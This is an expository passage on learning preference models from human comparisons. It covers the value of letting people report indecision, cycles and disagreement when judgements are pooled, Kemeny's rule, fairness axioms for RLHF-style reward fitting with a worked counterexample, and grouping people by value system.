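Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure the cost of forcing people to answer. Each simulated person had weights on five features and compared candidates for a scarce good. Both thresholds were 0.25. The learner assumed an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, while people who were indifferent or in conflict chose in one of three ways. The losses below are shares of the available range of utility, averaged over 40 random sets of weights:

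| How people choose when undecided | Loss on an average decision | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important feature that is decisive alone | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned models made good decisions on average but occasionally very bad ones. Their weights were also quite inaccurate, with a total error of 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible. People who judged by a single feature made it look too important, which raised the highest weight by 0.13 on average. People who favoured candidates like themselves shifted the weights towards their own characteristics.

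Letting people say that they can't decide avoids these distortions and also provides information. For example, if F = (0, 5), G = (2, 0) and the conflict threshold is 0.1, a reported conflict shows that the donor gives fairness between 24.7 and 32.8 per cent of the weight. Choosing F would show only that fairness has at least 32.8 per cent, and choosing G only that fairness has at most 24.7 per cent.

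With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used reports of indecision brought the total weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. Flanigan and Si also simulated people who were never undecided and answered exactly as a Bradley–Terry learner assumes. That learner's error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, so using reports of indecision cut the number of questions needed for an error below 0.05 by more than three quarters. A learner that dropped the undecided answers did worse than both, with an error of 0.34 after 100 questions. The results were almost the same whether people distinguished indifference from conflict or just reported that they couldn't decide.

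The gain depends on how often people are undecided. When both thresholds were very high, the ideal forced answers did better. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise, whereas real people might say "can't decide" to save effort. The learner also chose its own questions, and Flanigan and Si warn that the benefit may be smaller with passively collected data, where reports of indecision may be rarer or less informative.

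### Pooling several people's judgements

People disagree with each other much more than with themselves. Boerstler and colleagues' second study included three pairs chosen to divide opinion, on which the more popular patient received 63.2, 52.9 and 71.9 per cent of all answers. A single model for everyone must therefore contradict at least 37, 47 and 28 per cent of the answers to those pairs, compared with 12 to 14 per cent if each person has their own model. On the easy pairs, more than 99 per cent of answers agreed.

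Pooling can create cycles that no individual has. Suppose three donors judge programmes P, Q and R by three features: people helped, fairness and lasting effect. Each donor cares about only one feature:

| Programme | People helped | Fairness | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The donor who cares about people helped ranks the options P, Q, R. The one who cares about fairness ranks them Q, R, P, and the one who cares about lasting effect ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. A separate linear model can fit each donor's judgements perfectly, but any single model for all three contradicts at least four of their nine judgements. The ranking P, Q, R contradicts exactly four, because it goes against one donor on P and Q, one on Q and R, and two on R and P.

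With only two features and non-negative weights, an odd number of linear donors can't produce such a cycle, leaving ties aside. If the donors are ordered by how much weight they give fairness, the weighted sum for any pair of programmes changes sign at most once along the order, so the donors who prefer one programme are all at one end. Whichever group includes the middle donor is a majority, so the middle donor agrees with the majority on every pair. If everyone has judged every pair, that donor's weights therefore minimise disagreement.

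Kemeny's voting rule takes a complete ranking from each voter and chooses the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with them. Finding that ranking is as hard as minimising disagreement for an arbitrary list of comparisons, because two voters can represent each comparison. For "x over y", one voter ranks x first, y second and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest first, in the reverse of that order, followed by x and then y. The two voters agree that x is better than y and cancel out on every other pair. Any ranking therefore has two disagreements for each original comparison it contradicts, plus a number that is the same for every ranking.

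### Which fairness conditions fail?

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask what happens when one linear reward model has to represent many people, each with their own linear model. They test fitting methods against two conditions from voting theory:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers x to y, the fitted model ranks x above y.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some linear model agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted model produces the same ranking.

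They prove that minimising a convex loss such as the logistic or hinge loss violates both conditions on some data, even if everyone judges every pair.

Their proof starts with three well-separated options and adds a near-copy of each. The following version shows the failure for the logistic loss. Three people have the weights (1, 4), and a fourth has (−1, 0). The last column gives the scores of the model that minimises the loss over all their judgements, whose weights are about (0.71, 0.08):

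| Option | Features | Score for the three | Score for the fourth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 1.5 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.8 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four people prefer c′ to c, but the fitted model ranks c higher. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because the weights (1, 4) match the majority preference on every pair.

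Options c and c′ are almost identical, so their order hardly affects the loss, and the other options determine the weights. Three quarters of the people rank a above b above c, and the rest rank them in reverse. The loss is lowest when the scores of a, b and c are roughly evenly spaced, which requires a weight near zero on the second feature. But everyone in the majority prefers c′ to c because of its second feature.

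Minimising disagreement would have avoided the mistake here. The weights (1, 4) contradict 14 of the 60 judgements, all of them the fourth person's, while the fitted model contradicts 18. But Ge and colleagues show that Kemeny's rule, which minimises disagreement, can violate Pareto optimality when it must choose a ranking that some linear model produces. Without that restriction, it always satisfies Pareto optimality.

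Computing the loss only from the majority's verdict on each pair restores majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality. No method that produces linear rankings from majority verdicts alone can guarantee Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a method that also records which preferences are unanimous. It gives each option a point for every other option that it beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some linear model could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference or the places already filled, and picks the one with the most points. The method satisfies both conditions, and it takes polynomial time because each check is a linear programme.

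Another approach is to fit a model to each person's judgements separately and average the weights, as Zilberstein and colleagues do for their 26 participants. This respects unanimous preferences, because if every person's weights rank x above y, so does their average. But it can override a majority. In the example, if we scale each person's weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, the average is (−0.1, 0.6), which ranks b above a, although three of the four people prefer a. Averaging also requires enough judgements from each person to estimate their weights, and Ge and colleagues expect real projects to collect only a few per person.

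An average can also hide how much people differ. In the heart study, the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match had an average weight of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

### Learning several sets of weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people largely agree on what each value means, for example on which of two courses of action is fairer, but differ in how much each value matters to them. Their method therefore uses comparisons of options on each value separately as well as overall. It divides people into groups and learns a shared scoring function for each value, and a set of weights and a policy for each group.

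Two measures based on counting disagreements describe how well a division into groups works. Representativeness is 1 minus the average share of pairs on which a person disagrees with their group's model. Conciseness is the smallest share of pairs on which any two groups' models disagree, so it is low if two groups have nearly the same model. The method looks for a division in which the average disagreement within groups is small compared with the smallest disagreement between them.

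The three donors who produced the cycle made nine judgements, and any model contradicts at least four of them, so a single group has a representativeness of at most 56 per cent. Representativeness rises to 78 per cent if the donor who cares about people helped and the donor who cares about fairness form one group, with the ranking Q, P, R, and the third donor forms another. The two groups' models then disagree on every pair, so conciseness is 100 per cent. Giving each donor a separate group raises representativeness to 100 per cent but lowers conciseness to 67 per cent.
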